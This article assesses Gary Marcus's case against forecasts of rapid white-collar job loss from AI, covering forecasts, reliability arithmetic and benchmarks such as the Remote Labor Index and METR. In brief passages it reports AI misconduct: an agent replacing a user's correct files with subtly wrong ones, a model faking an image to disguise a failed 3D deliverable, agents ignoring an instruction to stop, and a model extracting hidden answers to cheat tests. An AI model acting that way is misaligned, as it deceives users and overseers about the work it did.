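# Gary Marcus's case against forecasts of rapid mass job loss from AI

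## Marcus's position and the forecasts he disputes

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University who has long criticized technology companies' claims about artificial intelligence. He has written six books, including *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024), and campaigns for regulation of the industry, most recently in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). During 2026 he has also disputed predictions by executives and investors that AI will soon take over much of the work in white-collar fields such as law, accounting, finance and programming.

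The forecasts in dispute concern large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. LLMs underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a browser, files or code. A task is one piece of work, while a job is the bundle of tasks, responsibilities and relationships for which an employer pays one person. AI that takes over some of a worker's tasks may help that worker do the job (augmentation) or remove the need for the worker (displacement). Forecasters disagree about which will happen, and when, partly because they have to guess several things at once. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists the speed of technical progress, how quickly businesses adopt AI, the price of the models and how well firms and workers can adapt.

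### Replacement eventually, but not soon

Marcus expects AI to replace most human labour eventually. In February 2026 he said that this would probably happen over the next century but was unlikely in the next year or two, according to Business Insider's *Gary Marcus calls out viral AI essay as alarmist 'hype'* (2026). He narrowed that range somewhat in an April article for Fortune, *9 reasons AI isn’t going to take your job (yet)* (Marcus, 2026), where he wrote that the situation would most likely not change until AI made more radical advances, which "could be a decade or more away". The word "could" makes this a loose estimate rather than a dated forecast.

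For now, he describes AI as a tool that speeds up some workers but seldom replaces one entirely. Current systems are "jagged", strong at some tasks and weak at others that seem no harder to a person, and their mistakes are sometimes hard to detect. He thinks the main danger to junior staff is that their bosses overrate the technology. Those executives may cut or freeze hiring and later have to reverse course, as he says the payments company Klarna did. Because he too expects some employers to shed staff in the name of AI, layoffs would prove him wrong only if they lasted and the firms' work still got done.

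Marcus's view of the long run has changed little. MIT IDE's *Gary Marcus Probes AI's Limitations* (2017) reports that he said at a seminar that year that automated diagnosis and domestic robots still had a long way to go. In May 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, would eventually replace a large fraction of human jobs. He said nobody knew whether this would take ten years or a hundred.

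He has also put money on the slower timetable. In 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that he publicly rejected the prediction and that an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. In a second bet, which is still running, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten demanding tasks. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity; if not, Brundage gives $20,000. Neither bet is about employment, but both concern the level of ability that forecasts of mass job loss assume.

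### Three forecasts and Marcus's answers

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave the best-known warning in May 2025. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. He spoke of technology, finance, law and consulting in particular. According to Axios, he and others feared that employers would stop creating jobs, stop refilling vacant ones, and then replace people with AI agents almost overnight.

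Amodei's reasoning starts from scaling laws, the observed tendency of AI models to become more capable as developers train them with more computing power. In a January 2026 essay, summarised in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that if this trend continues, which he granted was not certain, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. A machine that replaces one skill leaves workers other skills to sell, but Amodei thinks AI will replace human thinking much more generally, and faster than earlier technologies replaced anything, so displaced workers would have fewer jobs to move to and less time to make the move.

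Marcus answers Amodei with Anthropic's own research. The company had compared what AI could in theory do in fields such as finance and architecture with its "observed coverage", a measure of how much of an occupation's work people actually use AI for. Marcus called the observed part "a comically small fraction" of the theoretical one. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks mass replacement is already happening, but a weaker one to Amodei, whose forecast depends on models that did not exist when Anthropic took the measurement. One would also expect a gap between potential and use early in a rapid change. The main disagreement is over the first step of Amodei's argument, that more of the same kind of progress will be enough. Marcus thinks something radically new has to come first.

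Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, was bolder about timing. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that AI would reach human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks. He said of the computer work done by lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft's AI boss says AI can replace every white collar job*). That puts the deadline between February and August 2027.

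Suleyman spoke of tasks, but some headlines went further. The Tom's Hardware headline referred to replacing every white-collar job, and the headline on Angelo (2026), *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, referred to automating all white-collar work. Michael Davis, a research fellow in law at the University of Technology Sydney, found Suleyman's examples fairly mundane in a UTS commentary (2026). They included writing documents, filling in spreadsheets and looking things up. In Suleyman's medical example, AI reads the patient's record and proposes a diagnosis, while the doctor keeps the job and spends the time saved on patient care.

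Marcus's Fortune article does not mention Suleyman, but its remark that "tasks aren't jobs" applies directly to the headlines. It is a weaker objection to what Suleyman actually said, since people may still be needed even if most of their tasks are automated. The two men disagree more directly about how many tasks AI can do. Marcus told Business Insider that AI could do "a small subset of the tasks" in a given field and rarely everything a person does in it, while Suleyman expects it to do most of them by the summer of 2027. Both cannot be right for long. Suleyman said this "will" happen, so his forecast can be checked at that date, whereas Amodei said only what "could" happen.

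The third forecast came from outside the large laboratories. In February 2026 Matt Shumer, chief executive of OthersideAI, which sells an AI writing assistant, published a 5,000-word essay on X called "Something Big Is Happening". Kahn (2026) thought its assumptions flawed, but reported in *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers* that it had more than 55 million views within a day. Shumer predicted a disruption worse than Covid that would reach most jobs done on a screen. He wrote that his company no longer needed him for the technical part of his work, and that other people's turn was coming. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* reports that he said the change had "already started" and advised readers to get their finances in order.

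Marcus attacked Shumer's forecast at greater length than any other. In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, he called it "weaponized hype" and complained that Shumer had no data to show that AI could write whole complex applications without errors. Shumer had cited measurements by METR, a research organisation that tracks how long a task AI can complete, without telling readers that the measure requires only a 50% success rate and, Marcus added, covers only coding. He had also left out a METR study in which programmers believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Marcus also questioned Shumer's credibility, recalling an earlier model of his whose advertised results did not replicate. This has some relevance because so much of Shumer's essay is personal testimony.

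In the same post Marcus conceded Shumer's point that coding systems had improved in the preceding months, and that users could leave the newest ones to work on their own for longer. A programmer friend had told him that the systems now sometimes produced a correct program from a plain description. The friend thought this made them more dangerous, since people stop checking work that usually looks right. Marcus's quarrel with Shumer is therefore mainly about how far anyone can rely on the tools and whether programmers' experience will carry over to other professions.

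### Past errors

One reason Marcus distrusts such forecasts in general is that experts have made similar predictions before and been badly wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because "within five years, deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". Marcus wrote in April 2026 that AI had replaced few radiologists, if any. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, promised in 2012 that driverless cars would be everywhere by 2017. Fourteen years after that promise, Marcus described them as still a limited experiment in a few fair-weather cities.

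Hinton's sentence was about AI's ability to read scans, and his advice about training assumed that employment would follow from it. Marcus's rebuttal, which is about employment, leaves open how well the software reads scans. That matters little to his argument: if a machine can become good at a central task of a profession without putting most of its workers out of a job, Amodei's and Shumer's inference from ability to job loss needs more support than they give it. Brin, by contrast, was wrong about the date, but driverless cars now carry passengers in some cities.

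Two failed forecasts about driving and diagnosis, chosen because they failed, cannot settle what will happen to accountants. A single error in driving or diagnosis can kill, while in much office work a colleague can correct a bad draft, so AI could spread through offices faster than it spread through hospitals or onto roads. Forecasters have also sometimes underestimated the technology. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points out that in four years AI went from struggling with a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

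Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in May 2026 that he and his colleagues had been "roughly right" about the technology since they launched ChatGPT in 2022 and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic consequences, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026). If his assessment is accurate, Marcus's historical argument works better against predictions about jobs than against predictions about what AI will be able to do.

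### Motives

Marcus's other general reason for doubting the forecasts is that the forecasters have something to sell. He wrote that chief executives who warn of an employment catastrophe may be covering themselves in case it happens, or may want the public to drive up the value of their companies. Investors will pay a great deal for shares in a company if they believe its product will do the work of half the junior staff in finance and law. Axios noted that Amodei gave his warning after a day on stage promoting the product he was warning about.

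But a financial interest in AI does not lead every forecaster to the same prediction. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies depend on and had just become the most valuable company in history when he spoke to Axios in July 2025. He predicted more jobs and said he did not know why AI companies were trying to scare people, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Jensen vs. Dario* (2025). Altman played down the danger in the same weeks that OpenAI was preparing to go public, at a valuation that Reuters said could reach $1 trillion. If greed can explain both alarm and reassurance, it does not help us decide which is correct.

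Amodei has answered the charge more than once. In 2025 he said that the makers of the technology had "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming", and asked sceptics to consider what would follow if the warnings were right. He also proposed a "token tax" that would give the government perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from their models to redistribute, and said that this was not in his economic interest. The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI 'doom marketing' critics* (2026) reports that by June 2026 he was responding to critics, including Huang, who called his warnings "doom marketing". In an essay that month, he wrote that he warns of job losses so that governments and companies have time to adapt. None of this proves that he is sincere, and he risks little by offering to pay a tax that no legislature has passed. Marcus's point is a reason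 to ask for evidence before believing an executive, but it isn't evidence against the forecast, because a forecaster's motives don't determine whether the forecast is right.

### How Amodei and Altman changed their framing in 2026

In January 2026 Amodei was still warning of a lasting underclass of unemployed or very poorly paid workers. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that on 5 May, on stage in New York with the head of JPMorgan Chase, Amodei instead invoked the Jevons paradox. It is named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. On this reasoning, if AI does 90% of a job, people spend all their time on the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive, and cheaper services attract new demand. Amodei immediately added that AI was moving faster than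 earlier technologies and that a system under that much strain might behave strangely. Lichtenberg thought the new tone could mean either that Amodei had changed his mind on the evidence or that the talk of a bloodbath had become politically damaging while Anthropic was fighting a lawsuit with the Pentagon.

Altman retreated more plainly three weeks later. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong", but he said the risk might still prove real. He explained that he had let an AI answer his messages, found that people cared about dealing with a person, and concluded that many jobs contain a human part that AI will not take over. Unlike Altman's explanation, Marcus's case depends on the errors AI makes and would weaken if AI stopped making them.

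Anthropic did not follow him. That same week its co-founder Chris Olah spoke at the Vatican of "a real possibility" that AI would displace labour on a very large scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). In June Amodei wrote that there was a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss despite all efforts to prevent it, and that this might be intrinsic to a technology that broadly replicates human thought. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026), published that month, also says that some displacement may be intrinsic but gives no estimate of how much. Cal Newport, who writes about technology and work, read Altman's and Amodei's remarks in May as a retreat from the comparison with industrial automation. That seems right for Altman. Amodei's June essay still warns of the danger, but his position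 is now easier to defend and harder to test because the essay omits the figures and the deadline.

Within Anthropic, the view closest to Marcus's is that of Peter McCrory, its head of economics. *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that McCrory wrote in July that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market so far and expected no noticeable rise in unemployment from it over the following year. He gave much the same reason as Marcus, that AI's abilities remain "stubbornly jagged" and there is no occupation in which Claude handles every task. In an October post, *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026), Marcus called the effects on employment "more modest than some people expected". McCrory, however, describes a way Amodei's scenario could still happen that does not appear among Marcus's nine reasons. If AI begins to automate innovation,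 with each generation of models helping to build a better one, standard economic models allow for a far more drastic outcome, though McCrory does not expect this soon.

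## The argument from unreliability

Marcus expects displacement to be slow mainly because AI makes mistakes, and he held this view long before the present dispute. In 2023 Marcus wrote that he had been complaining for 22 years about hallucinations, the false statements that AI systems present as fact. If nobody could fix them, he argued, AI that generates text and images would probably not have the economic impact people were expecting. His 2026 article and interviews apply the same idea to jobs. Put in order, the argument runs:

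1. Current AI is jagged.
2. Even at tasks it is good at, it makes mistakes, and some of them are hard to detect.
3. Many jobs punish mistakes heavily. Marcus's example is accounting.
4. Most jobs include tasks that AI cannot do.
5. So AI will usually assist workers and will seldom replace them.

As an example of a hard-to-detect mistake, Marcus cites the journalist Kelsey Piper, who was building an app with Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. Claude Code deleted her correct recordings of English speech sounds and replaced them with AI-generated ones that were "all subtly wrong". A tester who checked only that every file played would have missed the problem. Accounting errors can be similarly hard to detect. If software records a repair bill as an equipment purchase, the books still balance, but the company's profit is wrong and its tax return may be too.

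Marcus says the work AI still struggles with includes reading charts, blueprints and maps, as well as most physical labour. He thinks AI's mistakes come from the way the technology works. In 2023 he described it as "built on autocompletion, not factuality". A language model learns which words are likely to come next, and a likely sentence can be false. He told Communications of the ACM that researchers should try combining neural networks with classical AI, which reasons by explicit rules, though he doubted this would be enough.

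### How errors compound

Marcus wrote in February 2026 that no AI system came close to reliably doing every five-hour task that people can do. He gave no arithmetic, but a hypothetical example shows why length matters. Suppose a task has 20 steps, every step must succeed, and success at one does not change the odds at the others. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the task about 82% of the time (0.99 to the 20th power). At 95% per step, the figure is about 36%.

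By the same arithmetic, people would often fail at long tasks, because they also make occasional mistakes. They succeed because they notice and fix most of those mistakes, and AI systems can do this too. If a checker catches and repairs nine out of ten errors, a system that is 95% reliable per step becomes 99.5% reliable, and it completes all 20 steps about 90% of the time. Developers and users already build such checks. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI at work, describes giving Anthropic's newest model a large research project. The model had "critic agents" go over every word and fact-checking agents compare the claims with the sources.

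But a checker built on the same model may miss the same errors. If it catches only half of them, the 20-step task succeeds about 60% of the time. Compounding is therefore a serious obstacle mainly where mistakes are hard to detect. A programming error is obvious when it crashes the program, but a misclassified repair bill can sit in the accounts until an auditor finds it. This is one reason to doubt that AI's rapid progress in programming, which Shumer's essay relied on, will carry over to accounting at the same speed.

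### The cost of checking

When software cannot catch its own mistakes, a person has to check its work. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology, calls this the "verification burden". Her essay *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (Kansas Press Association, 2026) compares AI to a fast and polished intern who delivers good and bad work in the same confident voice, which leaves the supervisor with few clues about where to look. It is also hard to know when to stop checking. People can usually tell when something they are writing is finished, but according to a passage quoted in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), a checker cannot tell in advance whether there is a mistake, where it is or what it looks like.

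Another illustration, also not Marcus's, shows when AI saves time even though a person must check its output. Let H be the minutes a person needs to do a task alone, c the minutes needed to check the AI's output, and p the probability that the output is usable. Assume that the AI takes no time to run and that the person starts again from scratch when the output is unusable. The expected time with AI is c + (1 − p)H, which is less than H only when c is less than pH.

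If a task takes a worker 60 minutes and an AI's output is usable three times in four, using the AI saves time only when checking takes less than 45 minutes. Redoing the task when the output is unusable adds an average of 15 minutes. With a 20-minute check, the expected time is therefore 20 + 15 = 35 minutes. With a 50-minute check and the same accuracy, it is 65 minutes, which is longer than doing the task without AI.

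AI is more trouble than it is worth only for work that is slow to check, though Wilkins draws the broader conclusion from Feigh's essay that it is more trouble than it is worth in general. Even in accounting, checking seems to cancel only part of the time AI saves, judging by Gaetano's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* (2026). Lost time may not be the only drawback, though. Marcus told Business Insider, in *Gary Marcus says AI fatigue could hit coders* (2026), that programmers now feel they are "debugging somebody else's code", which he called not particularly fun. Steve Yegge, a veteran engineer quoted in the same article, thought a company might get only three productive hours a day from someone working with AI at full speed.

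Now suppose that the 20-minute check, which so far has caught every bad output, misses one in five. The worker redoes fewer tasks and spends an average of 32 minutes on each. Over 20 tasks, the worker saves a little more than nine hours but lets through an average of one mistake. If a typical undetected mistake takes longer than that to fix, AI has made things worse. Few mistakes in a marketing draft would take that long, but a mistake in a tax return easily could.

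Marcus's programmer friend worried that people would stop checking as the systems came to look right more often. The same numbers partly support his worry. Suppose the AI improves until 95% of its output is usable, and the worker, reassured, stops checking altogether. One task in 20 still goes out with an error, as before, although the AI now makes only a fifth as many mistakes. But the worker also saves the full hour on every task, so the AI is more useful overall than it was. For the improved system to be more dangerous, as the friend believes, people would have to cut back on checking faster than the AI improves, or begin to trust it with work where mistakes do more harm.

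### Fewer workers without full automation

The calculation that shows how much time checking takes also reveals a gap in Marcus's argument. Even if an AI fails a quarter of the time and a person checks everything it does, it still cuts the average task from 60 minutes to 35, a saving of about 40%. An office could then do the same work with six people instead of ten, leaving four out of work even though no job has been fully automated and the remaining employees all use AI as an assistant.

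"Tasks aren't jobs" is a sound reply to anyone who infers from a list of automated tasks that a profession will vanish. But employment in the profession could still fall, because an employer that needs fewer hours of work can cut staff even if AI can't do any one person's entire job. Amodei's forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear does not require AI to do everything a junior employee does.

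One reply is that demand may grow, as Amodei suggested when he invoked the Jevons paradox. *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs* gives the example of Henry Ford's assembly line, which from 1913 let far fewer workers build each car, yet employment in the industry did not collapse. In an essay reported by Fortune (2026), David George of the venture capital firm a16z argues more generally that the pessimists commit the "lump-of-labor fallacy", the mistake of assuming that an economy has a fixed amount of work to do.

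He is right that the amount of work is not fixed, but a profession keeps its jobs only if demand for its work grows enough. In the example above, customers would have to buy about 70% more for all ten workers to keep their jobs. That is easy to imagine for software but harder for tax returns, since a company needs only one set a year however cheap they become, although it might spend some of the savings on financial advice. New work elsewhere in the economy may eventually employ the accountants who lose their jobs, but this would be a different defence from Marcus's.

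The other reply is that the remaining human tasks may become the bottleneck. Suppose only half of a 40-hour week is spent on tasks AI can help with. A 40% saving on those 20 hours frees eight hours, or a fifth of the week. Even a perfect AI that did its half instantly could at most double each person's output. The Irish Times' *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026) adds that the extra output might create more co-ordination and decision-making work for people.

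A firm could still gather the leftover human tasks into fewer jobs, unless it has a reason to keep them with the automated ones. The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu think firms often do. Their book *Messy Jobs*, discussed in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026), describes most jobs as "bundles of tasks that must be performed together". A radiologist finds an abnormality, compares it with the patient's history, decides how urgent it is, tells the other doctors and signs the report. Someone who did only the last three would still have to look at the scan. On this view, AI threatens jobs whose tasks are easy to separate, whether or not the tasks are difficult.

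Radiology supports Marcus's conclusion better than it supports his reasoning. Hospitals can now choose from more than 500 AI imaging products, according to Chicago Booth Review, and radiologists are in greater demand than when Hinton advised people to stop training them. Yet the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted by Willison in 2025, knew of no identified task at which radiologists beat AI. If he was right, AI's weakness at particular tasks cannot explain why radiologists are still needed. Narayanan suggested that the model of a job as a bundle of tasks might be incomplete, since few people could break their own job into tasks that, if automated, would automate the whole job. An ageing population has also increased the demand for scans, so the profession might have grown even if AI had made each radiologist much faster.

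### Human error

Marcus does not dispute that people make mistakes too and that employers hire them anyway. He told Communications of the ACM that the human mind gets results that are "not perfect" but in many ways much better than those of current AI. An employer choosing between a person and an AI system needs to know how much better the person's results would be, and at which tasks.

In the checking example, one AI-assisted task in 20 went out with an undetected error. If a person working alone would have let through just as many, AI saves 28 minutes per task without adding errors. If the person would have let through only one in 50, AI adds three errors per hundred tasks and saves about 47 hours. It is then worth using unless each additional error takes more than about 16 hours to fix. AI's mistakes are therefore not enough to show that a firm should keep its staff, since the firm also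 has to consider how many mistakes its staff would make.

Whether AI can replace a worker depends on more than its error rate, because someone has to answer for the result. Feigh cites the engineer David Woods, who in 1985 described a "responsibility-authority double bind" in which automation in practice makes the decisions while a person remains responsible for them. An accountant who signs off accounts prepared by AI is in this position. Managers also learn which colleagues are careless and about what, and adjust their checks to match. This is harder with jagged systems, because success at a difficult task is a poor guide to whether the system will manage an easy one. These are good reasons to keep a responsible person in the process, but jobs could still be lost, because one person can sign off work that several people used to do.

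### Mollick on jaggedness

Marcus's description of AI's mistakes may be out of date. In April he wrote that AI often made "silly" ones. In November 2026, after testing Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, Mollick judged that "the jaggedness is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He called the model "almost" AGI. He defined AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer, and noted that this definition leaves out most jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many.

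For the research project, Mollick asked Fable to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick checked the result himself and with other AI systems and found no major errors. He thought the work would have taken people months. The faults were in taste and judgment. Fable's first version was accurate but joyless, and its next was a children's game with bells to ring. When asked to explain why a poem's rhythm or word choice mattered, it wrote confident interpretations without considering what Auden had said about the poems. Mollick had to point out all of these problems, but Fable then fixed each one in minutes.

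凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese report on Mollick's experiments, describes a second test that went wrong. Fable and a team of agents built 328 virtual worlds in two days. When Mollick told them to stop adding worlds and polish the ones they had, they set up a bureaucracy with 87,000 words of rules. The report concludes that Fable can complete a very complicated task but does not stop when it should.

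If Mollick is right, Marcus's case is weaker. A reader can easily see that a website is dull, and the user does not have to redo the work by hand. Both of these make AI worth using for more tasks. The neglect of Auden's views is closer to the mistakes Marcus has in mind, because only someone who knew the subject would have spotted it. In both cases the work still needed a person with good judgment, though for far less time than doing the whole job would take. Mollick also asked Fable to launch a business. He stopped before the business had any customers, but suspected that a few hours of human work a week would be enough to make a real attempt.

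Mollick's tests are one enthusiast's experience with tasks he chose. Hong (2026) reported a less favourable result the same month in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models tested, including the two in the title, met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees. Marcus has changed his view only a little. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), published four days after Mollick's post, he repeated his warning that LLMs are unreliable and complained that they remain poor at following instructions. He allowed that "there is an argument that things are improving", but thought they might not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. However, investors could lose their money on a technology that was still good enough to let an accounting firm manage with fewer juniors.

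## Tests of AI on professional work

Researchers have also given AI systems real professional work and asked people to judge the results. In an April 2026 article for Fortune, Marcus relied on one such test, the Remote Labor Index, and wrote that AI had adequately completed fewer than 4.5% of the test's projects. That was accurate at the time, but by November the best score was 41.3%.

### The Remote Labor Index

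The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built the index with Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the index's 240 projects come from experienced freelancers on Upwork. Each consists of the client's brief, the necessary files and the freelancer's finished work. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

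Three human graders compare the AI's version of each project with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. A floor plan with one wrong wall fails just as an empty file does, so an AI can do a good deal of useful work and still have a low rate.

| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Projects passed |
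|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 of 240 |
| By April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 of 240 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | 35 of 218 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | about 99 of 240 |

The technology analyst Hinchcliffe (2026) writes in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that the November score comes from comparisons Anthropic published with its new model. The next best models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each reached about 21%. The score cannot keep growing this fast, since two more doublings would take it past 100%. But it rose tenfold in the seven months after Marcus cited it, so it is poor support for his view that the situation might not change for a decade.

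Part of the July jump came from a more generous test. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the spending limit per project rose from $30 to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text. Each system had up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. The researchers also added a critic agent, which opened the finished files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for revision until it approved the work or the money ran out. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had the same critic and scored only 6.3% and 8.3%, so the critic cannot explain Fable 5's lead, although Fable 5's larger budget may have helped.

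Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the run ended, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports. The other 22 were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). If Fable 5 had failed all 22, its score would still have been 14.6%. Scale Labs later listed it at 15.8%, so the missing results hardly affect the trend.

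An employer can use both a model and a critic agent, so it matters little which of them produces an improvement. Cost could matter more. If a client spent the full $150 on every project and could use only the 15.8% that passed, each usable result would cost about $950, well above the average project price of $633. At a pass rate of 41.3%, each usable result would cost about $360. A higher pass rate can quickly make an uneconomic tool economic, although the client would still have to find out which results were usable, and the cheaper projects may also be the easier ones for AI.

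AI is bad at finding the usable results. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its grades agreed with those of human graders on older AI models. It then passed 17.9% of projects by the newer GPT-5.5, while people passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and malformed. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it. This is strong evidence for Marcus's worry about mistakes that are hard to detect, and for the suspicion that an AI checker will share the weaknesses of the AI it checks.

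Most failures in the early runs were much easier for a client to notice. Scale Labs classed 45.6% of the failed projects as poor in quality, some of them childlike, and 35.7% as incomplete, with faults such as missing files or videos that stopped too soon. The early scores therefore reflected a lack of ability, which new models have tended to fix, more than the subtle unreliability central to Marcus's argument.

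The rise also bears on Marcus's claim that AI struggles with material other than language, such as charts, blueprints and maps. Many of the projects involve 3D models, architecture, graphic design or video. One of the July examples required a floor plan based on a scanned drawing, photographs and measurements, which is close to the kind of work he had in mind. The researchers found that newer models drew visibly more accurate plans, but none of the three Fable 5 examples they published was good enough to deliver. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the areas where the November model improved.

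Marcus's claim is probably weaker now than it was in April, because it would be hard for a model that could not work with images to pass 41.3% of such a collection. But the overall score does not show how much of the gain came from visual projects. Early successes were concentrated in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. In July, current models still could not transcribe music or test a video game by playing it, both of which a skilled professional can do fairly quickly.

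The index, which Marcus discussed alongside customer service, contains no customer service work. Its designers excluded physical labour, projects whose success takes a long time to judge, and work that involves dealing directly with clients. The projects they kept cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The score is therefore not evidence of how well AI can calm an angry customer, whether it is low, as it was in April, or rising.

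### METR's time horizons

The measurements Shumer cited come from METR, which expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs to do it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives the same tasks to an AI system, and fits a curve that relates the human time to the AI's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts that the AI will succeed half the time, not how long the AI itself can work.

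Marcus's first objection was that Shumer had not mentioned the 50% criterion. The curve shows how much this matters. It has roughly this form:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, P is the AI's chance of success and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. On this curve, those two figures give a β of about 0.8 and a 99% horizon of about half a minute.

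That last number is only an illustration. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many very short tasks, and a few faulty ones would distort the result. The curve is also a simplification. The statistician Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. But Marcus was clearly right that a model with a two-hour horizon cannot be trusted with two-hour tasks.

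His objection is weaker as an argument about timing. METR expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, which has recently doubled about every four months. At that rate, going from half a minute to an eight-hour working day takes about ten doublings, or a little over three years. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a slower pace of a little less than two doublings a year for 2019 to 2025, at which the same growth would take five or six years. If the trend holds, requiring 99% reliability adds years to the forecasts, but not necessarily the decade or more that Marcus suggested. He could reply that the trend may not hold without the radical advances he thinks necessary.

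A model with a 50% success rate may also be reliable on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A worker could safely hand over the first third, but with jagged systems it is difficult to know in advance which tasks those are. People also fail at some of the tasks, and METR originally excluded those failures when it averaged human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that including them would raise the AI horizons by 28–47% but barely change the doubling time.

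Marcus also objected that the measure covers only coding. This is nearly true of the main measurements, though METR has also looked at other fields and found similar growth from different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so AI could have an eight-hour horizon in programming and one of only a few minutes in other work. The Remote Labor Index supports Marcus more strongly. When the Center for AI Safety sorted the index's projects by how long they had taken people, AI did no worse on the long ones than on the short ones. For this mixture of work, "the length of task AI can do" is not a meaningful quantity, and trends in programming tasks can't be used to predict what will happen to architects or animators.

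Even for programming, the horizon has become difficult to measure. Early in 2026 the longest horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because METR had too few tasks long enough for the model to fail. By May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

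In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more than any other public model tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's 50% horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success, but METR did not consider either number robust. The cheating is relevant to Marcus's argument because an employer who checks only whether the software passes its tests could pay for work that the AI never did.

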